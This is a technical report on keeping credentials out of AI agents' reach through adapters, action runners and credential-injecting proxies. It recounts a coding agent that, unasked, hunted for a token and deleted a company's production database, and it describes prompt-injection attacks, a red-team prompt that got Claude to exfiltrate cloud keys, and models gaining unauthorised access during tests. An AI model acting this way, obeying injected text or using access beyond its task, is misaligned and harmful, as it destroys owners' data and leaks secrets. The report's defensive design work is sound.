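# Controlled execution of AI agents' actions through adapters and runners

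## What an agent, a credential and an intermediary are

Controlled execution is a way of connecting an AI agent to other computer systems. The agent asks for an action, such as sending an email or refunding a customer. Separate software, which the agent cannot alter, decides whether to allow the action and, if so, carries it out using the necessary password or key. Giving the agent the key directly is simpler, but the agent can then do everything the key permits. This is risky because language models make mistakes and outsiders can trick them.

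### How an agent acts

A language model takes in text and produces text. It cannot send an email or change a database. An agent is a language model running in a loop, and the ordinary program that runs the loop, the harness, treats some of the model's output as requests to do things. The developer gives the model a list of operations, each with a name, a description and the arguments it takes. To use one, the model emits a tool call, a structured request that names the operation and fills in the arguments. An agent that handles a shop's support mail might emit this:

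```
{ "id": "call_07",
  "name": "refund_order",
  "input": { "order": "1182", "amount": 40.00 } }
```

The harness reads the call, runs the code behind `refund_order`, and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The identifier matches the result to the call. The model then makes another call or ends the loop by writing a final answer. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, states that the model "never runs anything on its own". The model receives a description of each operation beforehand and the result afterwards, but it doesn't see the code.

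Nobody writes down the order of an agent's calls in advance. Muruaga points out in *Bounded Agents* (2026), a proposal for authorising agents' actions, that the sequence emerges from the model's context, which includes retrieved documents, the output of earlier calls and messages from other agents. An outsider may have written any of these.

Some tools allow a much wider range of actions than issuing a refund. Anthropic publishes ready-made definitions of tools for running shell commands, editing files and controlling a browser. The argument of a call to a shell tool is itself a small program, which can do whatever the underlying machine allows. Developers can confine such code to a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access to files and the network. OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents* separates the harness, which runs the loop, from the "compute", where the model's commands execute.

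### Why the outside system obeys

The payment company that receives the shop's refund request knows nothing about the model. It checks the credential that came with the request: a password, key or token that it accepts as proof of authority. On the web this is very often a bearer token. Jones and Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, the internet standard on the subject, define it as a token that any party in possession can use in any way that any other possessor can, without proving that it holds a cryptographic key. In practice it is a string of characters on one line of a web request:

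```
POST /v1/refunds HTTP/1.1
Host: payments.example.com
Authorization: Bearer 7hQx2.mZ9-kT4
```

The payment company confirms that the token is genuine and current, and that its scope, the set of actions it permits, includes refunds, and then pays the refund. Nothing in the request shows whether a clerk, an agent or a thief sent it, or why, and a stolen copy of the token works as well as the original. Tokens leak easily. Jones and Hardt, for instance, advise against putting one in a web address because servers are likely to log the address. Making tokens expire quickly limits the damage from a leak. The one in Jones and Hardt's sample response expires after an hour, but many services also issue keys that work until somebody revokes them.

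An agent's token is usually in one of three places: an environment variable, a configuration file on disk, or the prompt, where a developer may have pasted it. An environment variable is a named value that the operating system gives a program when it starts, and that the program normally passes on to any other program it launches. The prompt is the text of instructions that the model reads. It is the worst place for a token, because the model can repeat the token in anything it writes and every saved transcript contains a copy. The other two places are not much safer if the agent has a shell tool, because the agent can print the token with a one-line command. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* warns that code an agent generates can reach the files, credentials and network of the environment it runs in. An agent can therefore obtain a key from its environment even when the key is not in the prompt.

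Suppose a customer's email to the shop contains a line, in white type on a white background, telling the assistant to print its environment variables and post them to a web address. The model receives the operator's instructions and the customer's email as one body of text, and no marking guarantees that it will obey the instructions and treat the email only as information. Text that gets a model to follow an attacker's instructions is called prompt injection. Muruaga argues that the harm depends on the agent's authority as well as the model's resistance, because an agent with no means of sending data outside cannot leak documents, whatever the injected text says. This is right about the worst case, but how often that case occurs still depends on how often the model follows the injected instructions.

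### One request, two arrangements

A customer emails the shop asking for a $40 refund on order 1182. The table shows how that request is handled under each arrangement, and what an attacker could achieve with three hostile versions of the email.

| | The agent holds the key | The agent submits a request |
|---|---|---|
| What the model writes | A command that calls the payment company's refund address with the key from an environment variable | A tool call: `refund_order`, order 1182, $40 |
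| Where it goes | The harness runs the command in the sandbox | The harness passes the call to trusted software outside the sandbox |
| Who checks it | Nobody, beyond the limits built into the key | Ordinary code applies the policy: this customer placed the order, and the amount is no more than the price paid |
| Who uses the key | The agent's own command | An action runner, which adds the key and sends the request |
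| What the payment company does | Accepts a valid key and pays | Accepts a valid key and pays |
| What returns to the model | The payment company's full response | The outcome and a reference number |
| The email says to print the key | The attacker gets the key | The sandbox has no key to print |
| The email says to refund $4,000 | The money goes, if the account allows it | The policy refuses |
| The email falsely says that the goods never came | The money goes | The money goes, unless the policy also checks delivery records |

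The payment company cannot tell the two columns apart. They differ only on the shop's side, and hardly at all in the last row, where a request that follows the rules but is based on a lie gets through in both. An intermediary can enforce only rules that somebody has written into its policy and that it has the records to check.

*Scaling Managed Agents*, by Lance Martin, Gabe Cemaj and Michael Cohen, explains that Anthropic's commercial hosted agents originally ran in a single container, a packaged environment that held the harness, the credentials and the code Claude generated. A prompt injection therefore "only had to convince Claude to read its own environment" to expose the tokens, and an attacker who obtained them could start new, unrestricted sessions. Martin, Cemaj and Cohen considered narrower tokens an inadequate remedy because a narrow scope relies on a guess about what the model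 cannot do with a limited token, and that guess becomes outdated as models improve. In the later design, a vault outside the sandbox stores the tokens for custom tools. A proxy receives Claude's call with a token that identifies the session, fetches the matching credential and calls the outside service, without exposing the credential even to the harness.

The redesign also cut the median wait for a session's first output by roughly 60%, because sessions no longer had to wait for a container to start. Martin and his colleagues give no count of attacks before and after the change. They base their security argument on the design, which keeps the token out of the sandbox so that code running there cannot read it.

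Independent developers have arrived at much the same sequence of steps. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *How should AI agents safely execute real API actions?*, one developer proposed that the agent name a registered task, a control layer validate the inputs and apply the policy, a person approve anything risky, and the server fetch a credential only when it executes the task, then log the result. The developer was promoting a project built on this pattern and offered no measurements, so the post is better evidence that practitioners want the pattern than that it works.

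### Where the ideas come from

These ideas predate language models. In the 1970s, many people shared one large computer and some wrote their own programs for it, so the operators had to assume that a program might be malicious or contain mistakes.

The rule of least privilege, that every program and every user should have only the privileges the job requires, comes from *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975). Saltzer and Schroeder argued that the rule limits the damage from an accident or error, and that when somebody misuses a privilege, investigators have fewer programs to examine. For the shop, it means a key that can issue refunds but cannot change the bank account that receives the takings. The rule is hard to apply to agents, because the model works out the job as it goes along, while the operator has to fix the privileges beforehand. Operators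 are therefore tempted to grant enough privileges for any task the agent might meet.

Complete mediation requires the system to check every access to every object for authority. In *Basic Principles of Information Protection*, the first part of the same paper, Saltzer and Schroeder call it the primary underpinning of a protection system. The system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, and it must keep checking during start-up, recovery and maintenance. Designers should distrust any scheme that saves time by remembering an earlier answer, since the authority may have changed. A careful check on `refund_order` achieves little if the same agent has a shell tool and a second route to the payment company. Saltzer and Schroeder also say that a system should refuse by default and list what it permits, because someone soon complains when a legitimate action is missing from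 that list, whereas an action missing from a list of prohibitions may go through unnoticed.

The reference monitor is the component that does this checking. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, described it for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one machine. It compares each attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program with a list of what that user may do. Anderson set three requirements for any real mechanism of this kind:

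- It must be tamper-proof, since a check that the user can alter is worthless.
- The system must always invoke it. Any program that escapes the check becomes part of the security apparatus and has to meet the same standards.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing, because otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

Anderson applied the requirements to a commercial system of the day, the HIS 635 computer with its GCOS III operating system. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. But to read or write files, the program called on the operating system, most of which ran with that memory check suspended, so the system did not always invoke the mechanism. Treating the operating system itself as the mechanism would not have met the requirements either, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too many to verify, and testers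 had already broken into it several times.

A language model fails the same test because it is far too large to verify and anyone whose text it reads can influence it. Muruaga concludes that the model has to stay outside its own trust boundary. The model may not follow a prompt instruction such as "always ask before deleting", but separate code can enforce the rule by blocking any deletion that hasn't been approved.

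A confused deputy is a program that uses its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority, because somebody induced it to. The name comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), in which Hardy tells what he calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that turns source code into runnable code, kept usage statistics in a directory called SYSX, so the operators gave it permission to write to files there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was also in SYSX. The operating system let the compiler write to the file because the compiler had permission, and the billing records were lost.

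Hardy cannot find a faulty line in the compiler. Its code was correct when its developers wrote it and became wrong when someone else granted the permission. Checking for the name of the billing file would not have protected the other sensitive files, and refusing all writes to SYSX would have blocked people entitled to write there. The compiler had authority from two parties and could not indicate whose it was using for a particular write. Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to use it. The user would pass the compiler a capability for the output file, which they could do only if they already held one.

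An agent with a key is a deputy of this sort, with the added weakness that ordinary text can confuse it. Moving the key to other software does not remove the problem, because that software acts on the agent's requests and can also use its authority on the wrong person's behalf.

### What the words mean here

Vendors use these terms inconsistently. The runner in Anthropic's *Tool runner (SDK)* is library code that drives the agent loop. The one in OpenAI's *Running agents* does the same, calling the model and executing the tool calls repeatedly. Both are harnesses in this report's sense, and the name "runner" does not mean that either protects a key. Muruaga uses "gateway" for the point that enforces the policy, while OpenAI uses it for a sandbox's route to data and the web. Anthropic's "proxy" fetches credentials and also makes the calls. The two companies broadly agree on what "harness"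 means, but OpenAI suggests keeping authentication in the harness, while Anthropic keeps credentials out of it.

In this report, an *intermediary* is any trusted component between the agent and an external system. An *adapter* is an intermediary that offers the agent a few narrow operations, such as `refund_order`, and translates them into the external system's own requests. It develops from what Saltzer and Schroeder called a protected subsystem, a set of procedures that has sole access to certain data and that other programs can enter only at designated points. An *action runner* is a trusted process outside the agent that executes a permitted request with the credential and returns the result. A *credential broker* stores secrets and attaches them to requests, or issues short-lived tokens, without showing the secrets to the agent. One program may fill several of these roles, as Anthropic's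 proxy does.

A *gateway* is an intermediary that many agents share, so that an organisation can check and log all their calls in one place. Saltzer and Schroeder advised designers to minimise any mechanism that all users depend on, because each shared part is a possible path for information between users. A gateway is such a mechanism, and a flaw in it can expose every agent behind it.

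## What goes wrong when the agent holds the credential

When an agent can read a credential, the credential can be stolen or misused. It is stolen when the secret leaves the agent's environment and somebody else uses it from another machine. The agent itself can also misuse the credential by doing something the credential's owner did not want, either through its own error or because an attacker's text steered it.

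Theft and misuse of a credential need different remedies. A thief can keep using a stolen token after the owner has switched the agent off, so the owner has to revoke it. The best way to prevent theft is to keep the secret where the agent cannot read it. Revoking a token does not undo a refund that has already gone out, so to guard against misuse, the owner has to limit or check the action before it happens, or be able to reverse it afterwards.

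### Misuse: the PocketOS deletion

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the database of PocketOS, a small company that provides car-rental firms with software for reservations and payments. PocketOS kept the database with Railway, a cloud provider. The agent was Cursor, a commercial programming tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6.

The main source is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, a post that the company's founder, Jer Crane, wrote the next day, before he knew whether Railway could recover anything. By his account, the agent was doing a routine task in staging, the copy of the system used for testing. It ran into a credential mismatch, which Crane does not explain, and decided to fix it by deleting a Railway volume (a unit of disk storage), though nobody had asked it to delete anything. It then searched for a token that would let it delete the volume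 and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains through Railway's command-line program.

Railway employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab gives the company's version in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He confirms that the token was on the user's machine and that the call deleted a production volume holding live data. He also repeats the claim that the agent was trying to fix something unrelated, but Railway's records would show only the request that reached its servers. The claims about the agent's search for a token and its reason for the deletion therefore depend on Crane's account.

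The request consisted of one operation, `volumeDelete`, with the volume's identifier and the token. Railway's API carried it out immediately without requiring confirmation, as it would have for a deployment script. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane complains that every Railway token is in effect all-powerful and that the page for creating one gave no warning. Abdelwahab answers that Railway also offered tokens limited to one workspace, one project or one environment, such as staging, but that this one covered the whole account. He concedes that the page did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest path produced the broadest token. Part of the disagreement is that the narrower tokens limit where a token works, while Crane wanted to limit what it can do. A token for managing the live site's domains has to work in production,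 and nothing in Abdelwahab's description suggests that a project token would have been unable to delete a volume there. Of the tokens he lists, only OAuth tokens, which are for outside applications, carry permissions that the user grants individually.

The backups seemed to have been deleted too. Railway kept a volume's backups on the volume itself, and wiping a volume deletes them, according to the Railway documentation Crane quotes. PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy. On Saturday morning the rental firms had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars, so Crane spent the day helping to rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

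Railway recovered the data. According to Abdelwahab, the company keeps separate off-site copies for disasters, and the deletion had spread to the ordinary backups, which made them look unavailable in the dashboard. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces Crane's post of 27 April confirming the recovery. PocketOS suffered a weekend of disruption rather than the permanent loss Crane feared when he wrote his account.

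Railway already gave users 48 hours to undo volume deletions made through its dashboard, but not those made through its API. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on the company's support forum, an employee told a customer whose volume had gone on 13 April that API deletions were immediate and permanent. After the PocketOS case, Railway extended the 48-hour soft delete, which keeps the data until the period ends, to the API. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced the change on 1 May, saying that one command "shouldn't be enough to wipe a production database". The change makes the same mistake reversible but doesn't narrow any token's permissions. On permissions, Abdelwahab promised only that Railway would look again at how the token creation page presents the choices.

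When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it answered that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked whether the environments shared the volume, and had broken its rules. This answer, which Crane calls a confession, is the best-known part of the story and the weakest evidence. In ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe*, Darren Guccione, head of the security company Keeper Security, treats it as revealing. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* seems wiser to caution that some of the details are a chatbot's report on itself. A language model asked to explain a past action writes something that fits the transcript and the question, which may not be what led to the action. Crane's post includes the answer and the deletion command but not the session log.

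The rule that the agent quoted against itself in its confession forbids destructive *git* commands (git is the program that tracks versions of source code). The deletion was a request to a cloud provider's API, so the rule did not cover it, if the agent quoted it correctly. Crane says that his project's own safety rules were also in force, and he concludes that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing". That conclusion does not depend on the confession, because the instructions did not stop the call, whatever they said.

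No attacker was involved, and the token went only to Railway, which was entitled to receive it. Better protection against theft would not have helped unless it also kept the token away from the agent. An adapter that could only add and remove domains would have given the agent no way to request the deletion, provided no other copy of the token was on the machine. Nobody had given the agent this token, but it could read the developer's files, so it effectively held every credential in them.

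### Theft: the phishing exercise

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal red-team exercise from February 2026. A researcher playing the attacker sent an employee an ordinary-looking email asking for help with running something. It included a prompt to paste into Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which works on the user's own machine with access to its files, shell and network. The prompt read like routine instructions, but its setup steps told Claude to read `~/.aws/credentials`, the file where Amazon's cloud tools keep a user's keys, encode the contents and send them to an outside address. The employee ran it. Over 25 runs of the same prompt, Claude sent the credentials 24 times.

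The result measures only how reliably one prompt worked once somebody had pasted it in, so we can't estimate from it how many employees would fall for such an email.

Model-level defences include training the model to resist attacks and running classifiers, which are separate models that inspect text or actions for signs of an attack. Anthropic explains that these defences are designed to detect material from elsewhere, such as a web page, that diverts the agent from what the user asked for. In this exercise the malicious instruction came from the user, so there was no conflict to detect.

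Anthropic adds that a human contractor with the same script would have done the same. This is debatable, because a careful contractor might ask why a setup step needs to encode cloud keys and send them to an unfamiliar address. The sequence of actions is suspicious whoever requests it, and a classifier that judged the actions without regard to the user's wishes might flag it. But Anthropic's preferred remedy doesn't depend on recognising suspicious actions. Egress controls can block the outgoing request whatever its purpose, although data can still leave through an allowed domain, and limits on the file system can keep the credentials file out of the agent's reach.

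After the exercise, the researchers posted the working prompt in the company's internal chat, and a colleague pointed out that some of the company's agents read that chat. The team then added a canary string, a distinctive piece of text that would let them detect whether an agent had picked up the prompt.

Attackers can sometimes steal an agent's credentials without manipulating the model. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that a brief search by a researcher named O'Reilly found hundreds of agent servers exposed to the internet. An intruder could obtain the configuration file, which contained every credential the agent used, and could also take data out through the agent's existing connections in a way that looked like normal traffic. Field Effect, a security company, caught a Cursor agent on a Mac running commands to fetch AMOS Stealer, malware that collects passwords and other secrets. Its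 analysts noted that coding agents also routinely download scripts, run them and read many files quickly, which makes the malware harder to spot. Secrets stored outside the developer's machine can be stolen too. Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues (2026) disclose in *Incident Report* that an attacker who broke into Railway itself in October 2026 decrypted customers' secrets in up to about 100,000 workspaces.

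### The five stages of exposure

Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, divide the path from a stored secret to the damage into five stages. They work for Corvic AI and test its credential vault in the same paper, so they have an interest in the remedy. The five stages are still useful for comparing the two cases.

| Stage | Phishing exercise | PocketOS | If the agent never holds the secret |
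|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction: somebody puts a reusable secret in a message, prompt, file or configuration | Cloud keys in a file on the employee's machine | Domain token in a file on the developer's machine | Disappears |
| Propagation: copies spread to the model's context, logs, memory, generated code and error messages | Claude reads the keys and encodes them | The agent puts the token into its command | Disappears |
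| Trigger: an injection, a malicious tool response or plain model error prompts disclosure or misuse | The pasted prompt | The agent's attempt to fix a credential mismatch | Remains, but cannot make the agent reveal the secret |
| Execution: a broad token permits a harmful action | Anything the cloud keys allow | The volume deletion | Remains for every operation the intermediary offers |
| Persistence: a long-lived token works outside the original session | The keys work elsewhere until someone revokes them | The token works until someone revokes it | Remains for copies that leak from elsewhere |

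Kenney and colleagues describe the introduction and propagation stages as "eliminable by construction". A log cannot contain a key that never entered the agent's environment. But if even one person pastes the key into a chat, both stages return. Kenney and colleagues cite a count by GitGuardian, which sells tools for detecting leaked secrets. It found 23.8 million secrets in the public code that developers added to GitHub in 2024, 25% more than the year before. They caution that detecting a secret doesn't show that it still worked or that anyone exploited it.

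They also point out that a token with permission to write keeps that permission when it is moved to a vault. They score each threat by multiplying its likelihood by its impact, both rated from 1 to 5. With a vault in place, the score for a secret pasted into a prompt falls from 25 to 4, for indirect prompt injection (instructions hidden in material the agent reads) from 25 to 12, and for a connection with excessive privileges only from 20 to 15. These scores are their own judgements, not measurements, but the ordering is plausible. In the PocketOS case, a vault that held the same token and passed on any request to Railway would have protected the token but would not have prevented the deletion of the database.

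Kenney and colleagues say that custody alone does not address persistence, yet they lower the score for replay of a long-lived token from 20 to 8. They most likely mean that a vault makes the token harder to steal through the agent but does not make it expire sooner.

### How often this happens

Public databases of AI incidents cannot show how often incidents happen, because they depend on what reaches the press and do not record how many agents ran without trouble. The AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) is a copy of a press article. It dates the PocketOS deletion to "Friday, April 25", which was a Saturday, and stops before the recovery. The OECD's AI incident monitor also has an entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), whose opening summary is labelled as AI-generated.

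Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a search of about 481 million transcripts from the company's red team, evaluations, training environments and other sources. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems, and no others as serious. All four happened in cybersecurity tests where Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had in fact connected it to the internet.

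Anthropic counted its own incidents, using its own model as the reviewer, and an earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed the fourth. The incidents were also break-ins during hacking tests, not cases of an agent misusing a key on its owner's machine. The figure of four in 481 million is therefore weak evidence of how often something like the PocketOS deletion occurs.

### Whether better models would be enough

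The figures give some support to the objection that this weakness is temporary. If models stop falling for injected text, an intermediary adds a lot of overhead to protect against a risk that has nearly gone.

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports tests in which a single strong attack succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time. Anthropic puts the rate at about 0.1% for the later Opus 4.7. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test included.

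The security firm Gray Swan supplied several of these tests and now publishes results for many companies' models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives some of the tracker's injection rates. The tests differ, so the rows below are comparable only where the source and the number of tries match.

| Model | Tries allowed | Attacks that succeeded | Reported by |
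|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 | 4.7% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 33.6% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 63% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1 | about 0.1% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100, adapted as the attack proceeds | 5–6% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15 | 5.5% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15 | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 15 | 2.3% | iAfrica |
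| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 15 | 94.3% | iAfrica |

The number of tries matters because sending another hostile email costs an attacker almost nothing. If each try succeeded independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At 0.1% a try, that gives about 10% after 100 tries, somewhat above the 5–6% that Anthropic reports. For Opus 4.5, the formula gives 99%, but the measured rate was 63%. Tries against the same target are evidently not independent, probably because some situations resist every attack and others fail after a few tries. The single-try rate still badly understates a persistent attacker's chance of success.

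How often attacks succeed also depends on their route and on the model. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks through chat, but on 3.77% of attacks hidden in material that an agent processes. Agents spend much of their time reading such material. The table also shows a gap between Gemini 4 Argon and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open model from Nvidia, so a company that picks a model for its price or because it can host the model itself may get very little resistance to prompt injection.

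A perfect score on these tests would not rule out either of this section's main cases, because the user gave the instruction in the phishing exercise and there was no attacker at PocketOS. Resisting hidden text is a different skill from questioning the user. Anthropic's system card reports that Opus 5.5 had strong injection results but, in agent settings without the production safeguards, refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

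Models are improving at avoiding unprompted misuse as well. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) reports an Anthropic test in deliberately weakened sandboxes. Claude Mythos 5 misused off-limits resources in 25.8% of scenarios and newer models did so in 0.6% to 1.6%, though these rates do not estimate everyday behaviour. Anthropic warns that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected ways around a restriction. Its automatic approval system for Claude Code stops about 83% of overeager actions before they run and lets the rest run.

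A failure rate of one in a thousand may be acceptable for an agent that can only draft replies or look up opening hours. But owners give better models more authority. Anthropic writes that a year earlier it would have refused outright to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, and that its developers now routinely grant such access. The expected loss is the chance of a failure multiplied by the damage it can do, so it can rise even while the percentages in the table fall.

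## Keeping secrets outside the agent's reach

An agent cannot leak a key that it never had, but the services it works with still require one. Credential injection solves this with a proxy, a program that relays traffic between the sandbox and the internet and adds the key to a request after it leaves the sandbox. Loganathan (2026), in *How Auth Proxy secures network access for LangSmith agent sandboxes*, argues that an agent needs to be able to call a particular service but usually doesn't need to hold the credential itself.

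To keep a key out of the agent's reach, the system has to add it to the request somewhere the agent cannot read it. Storing the key in a vault, a protected store for secrets, is not enough by itself. If a script in the sandbox fetches the key from the vault just before each call, the agent can run the same script and print the key.

### One request, step by step

Suppose the shop's agent has a shell tool and calls the payment company directly instead of using the `refund_order` operation. With credential injection, the request goes through these steps:

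1. The operator saves the real key outside the sandbox. Inside, the environment variable that would normally contain the key contains a placeholder, a string that the payment company would reject. The variable can't simply be empty, because many programs refuse to start without a key.
2. The agent runs a program that reads the placeholder, puts it where the key would go and sends the request.
3. The sandbox's network delivers the request to the proxy, which runs outside the sandbox.
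4. The proxy decrypts the request. Programs encrypt web requests so that only the destination can read them, and they check the destination's certificate to confirm its identity. The proxy presents its own certificate for `payments.example.com`, and the program accepts it because the operator has set up the sandbox to trust certificates that the proxy signs.
5. The proxy looks up the destination in its rules, which list the hosts that may receive each key.
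6. If the destination is on the list, the proxy writes the real key into the header.
7. The proxy encrypts the request again, sends it to the real payment company and passes the response back to the sandbox.

The request leaves the sandbox like this:

```
POST /v1/refunds HTTP/1.1
Host: payments.example.com
Authorization: Bearer placeholder-51c8

{ "order": "1182", "amount": 40.00 }
```

The payment company receives this:

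```
POST /v1/refunds HTTP/1.1
Host: payments.example.com
Authorization: Bearer 7hQx2.mZ9-kT4

{ "order": "1182", "amount": 40.00 }
```

If an attacker now uses an email to get the agent to print its environment variables and post them to a web address, the attacker gets `placeholder-51c8`. That string is harmless as long as outsiders cannot send their own requests through the proxy.

Docker, which makes software for running programs in isolated environments, injects credentials in two ways in its sandboxes for agents. According to Docker's *Manage credentials*, for services the proxy already knows, such as GitHub, the proxy overwrites whatever authentication header the sandbox sent, so the credential variable in the sandbox can hold a fixed word such as `proxy-managed`. For other services, Docker generates a random placeholder, and the proxy replaces it with the key when it appears in a request.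 Google's hosted Gemini agents can work similarly. In *Building Managed Agents That Use GitHub Without Exposing Your Token* (2026), the agent sets its GitHub token to "dummy" and a proxy replaces it.

### Which requests get the key

If the proxy added the payment key to every request, an attacker could tell the agent to contact the attacker's server, and the proxy would send the key there. Each key therefore needs a list of permitted destinations. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* strongly recommends such a list for its hosted agents, but developers can choose an "unrestricted" setting instead. The proxy then adds the key to requests to any host the sandbox can reach, and Anthropic notes that only the sandbox's general network policy limits where the key can go.

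Loganathan's rules can also match the path, the part of the address after the host name. A rule might let a GitHub token be sent only to `/user` and to paths under `/repos/`.

OpenShell, NVIDIA's software for running agents in sandboxes, lacked this protection in May 2026. Operators could list the hosts that belonged to each credential, and OpenShell used the list to decide where the sandbox could connect. But NVIDIA's *Providers v2* states that the list did "not yet restrict" which requests could receive the credential. An agent with access to GitHub and one other host could apparently send the GitHub placeholder to the other host, and the proxy would replace it with the real token.

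Where the placeholder appears in the request also matters. Suppose the agent reads hostile instructions to open a public issue on GitHub and include its token. The agent has only the placeholder, but if the proxy replaces placeholders in the body of a request, it writes the real token into the issue, and GitHub publishes it. The destination check doesn't prevent this, because GitHub is an allowed destination.

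Anthropic warns that agents often build a request's body from the content they are working on, and it describes replacing placeholders only in headers as the narrower choice. Developers have to select that option explicitly, because omitting the setting turns on replacement in both the headers and the body. In August 2026, Docker's *Manage credentials* still described a proxy that replaced custom placeholders anywhere in a request. Docker has since limited replacement to named headers.

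Services differ in where they expect the key. The messaging service Telegram, for instance, expects a bot's token in the path of the web address. NVIDIA's *Providers* lists headers, paths and query parameters (the values after the question mark in a web address) as places where OpenShell's proxy swaps in the real key, and excludes request bodies and cookies.

The designs also differ in how the proxy handles a placeholder that it cannot or may not replace. NVIDIA's proxy refuses the request, while Anthropic's forwards it with the placeholder still in it. Forwarding the placeholder exposes no secret but can cause an authentication error that confuses the developer.

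### What the agent can still read

The agent usually controls everything inside its sandbox, so what the operator puts there matters more than which proxy runs outside it. The table compares Docker's design with three that Anthropic offers.

| Arrangement | What the sandbox holds | Where the real secret is | What the agent could still read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docker's proxy on the developer's computer | A placeholder | The computer's keychain | Secrets in the shared project directory, and some that services send back |
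| Anthropic's vault for environment variables | A placeholder | The vault | Tokens that services send back |
| Anthropic's Git token | A repository with a working connection to its server | Anthropic does not say | Possibly the token |
| Anthropic's vault for MCP tools | No credential for the outside service | The vault | The results of its calls |

Docker's sandbox is a small virtual machine. Docker gives the agent full control inside it, including administrator rights, and relies on the machine's boundary to protect everything outside. But by default, Docker shares the developer's current directory with the sandbox. If that directory contains a file of keys, like the one on the PocketOS developer's machine, the agent can read them despite the proxy.

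When the proxy needs a secret, Docker can also fetch it by running a command on the developer's computer. Docker tells developers to keep the command's script, and any settings the script loads, out of directories that the sandbox can write to. Otherwise the agent could edit a script that later runs outside the sandbox with the developer's access.

During setup, Anthropic uses the repository's access token to copy the repository into the sandbox. It then wires the token into the Git remote, which is the stored address of the server that Git pushes to and pulls from, so that Git works "without the agent ever handling the token itself". Whether the agent could read the token depends on how it is wired in. Git can store a token as part of the remote's address, in a plain text file inside the repository, and the command `git remote -v` prints that address. The address doesn't contain the token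 if it leads to a proxy that adds the token instead.

Anthropic said it aimed to make tokens unreachable from the sandbox, which suggests a proxy, but it does not describe one for Git. Anthropic's *Accessing GitHub* says only that the company's API never returns the token and that developers can replace the token during a session. An operator can check by running the command in the sandbox. The result matters because Anthropic lists GitHub's `repo` permission as the one needed to copy a private repository, and on GitHub's older tokens this permission covers every private repository the token's owner can reach.

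**Anthropic's MCP vault.** The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. Anthropic's redesigned hosted agents call MCP tools through a proxy, using a session token. The proxy uses the tool server's address to look up the right credential in the vault. The agent doesn't even need a placeholder credential, because it doesn't write the web request itself.

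The session token is itself a bearer token, but only the proxy accepts it. A thief therefore has to reach the proxy, and can then do only what that session could do. If the proxy is open to the internet, the thief may still be able to do a great deal. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents*, Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, suggests tying any token the agent holds to the machine or container that requested it, so that a copy is useless elsewhere.

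### Keys in environment variables

NVIDIA's descriptions of OpenShell seem to contradict each other. *What is the best way to manage API keys for AI agents* (March 2026) says that the agent "receives the credentials as environment variables", but also says that agent code never handles the real keys. It adds that OpenShell purges credentials from a sandbox when it deletes the sandbox, which suggests that the sandbox contained them. *Which agent sandbox injects credentials at the gateway level* (June 2026) says that the keys are not in variables the agent can read directly, but that the gateway injects them "into the sandbox" during setup.

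The technical documentation offers a way to reconcile these statements. According to *Providers*, the environment variables contain placeholders, which the proxy replaces with the real credentials in outgoing requests. NVIDIA's *Credential Storage* describes the same arrangement for NemoClaw, a product that uses OpenShell's gateway. These documents are better evidence than the promotional answers because they explain the mechanism and its exceptions. For example, the proxy cannot replace placeholders in traffic it doesn't decrypt.

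The sandbox sends calls to language models by a separate route, through the internal address `inference.local`. There, OpenShell removes any credential the sandbox supplied and adds the real one.

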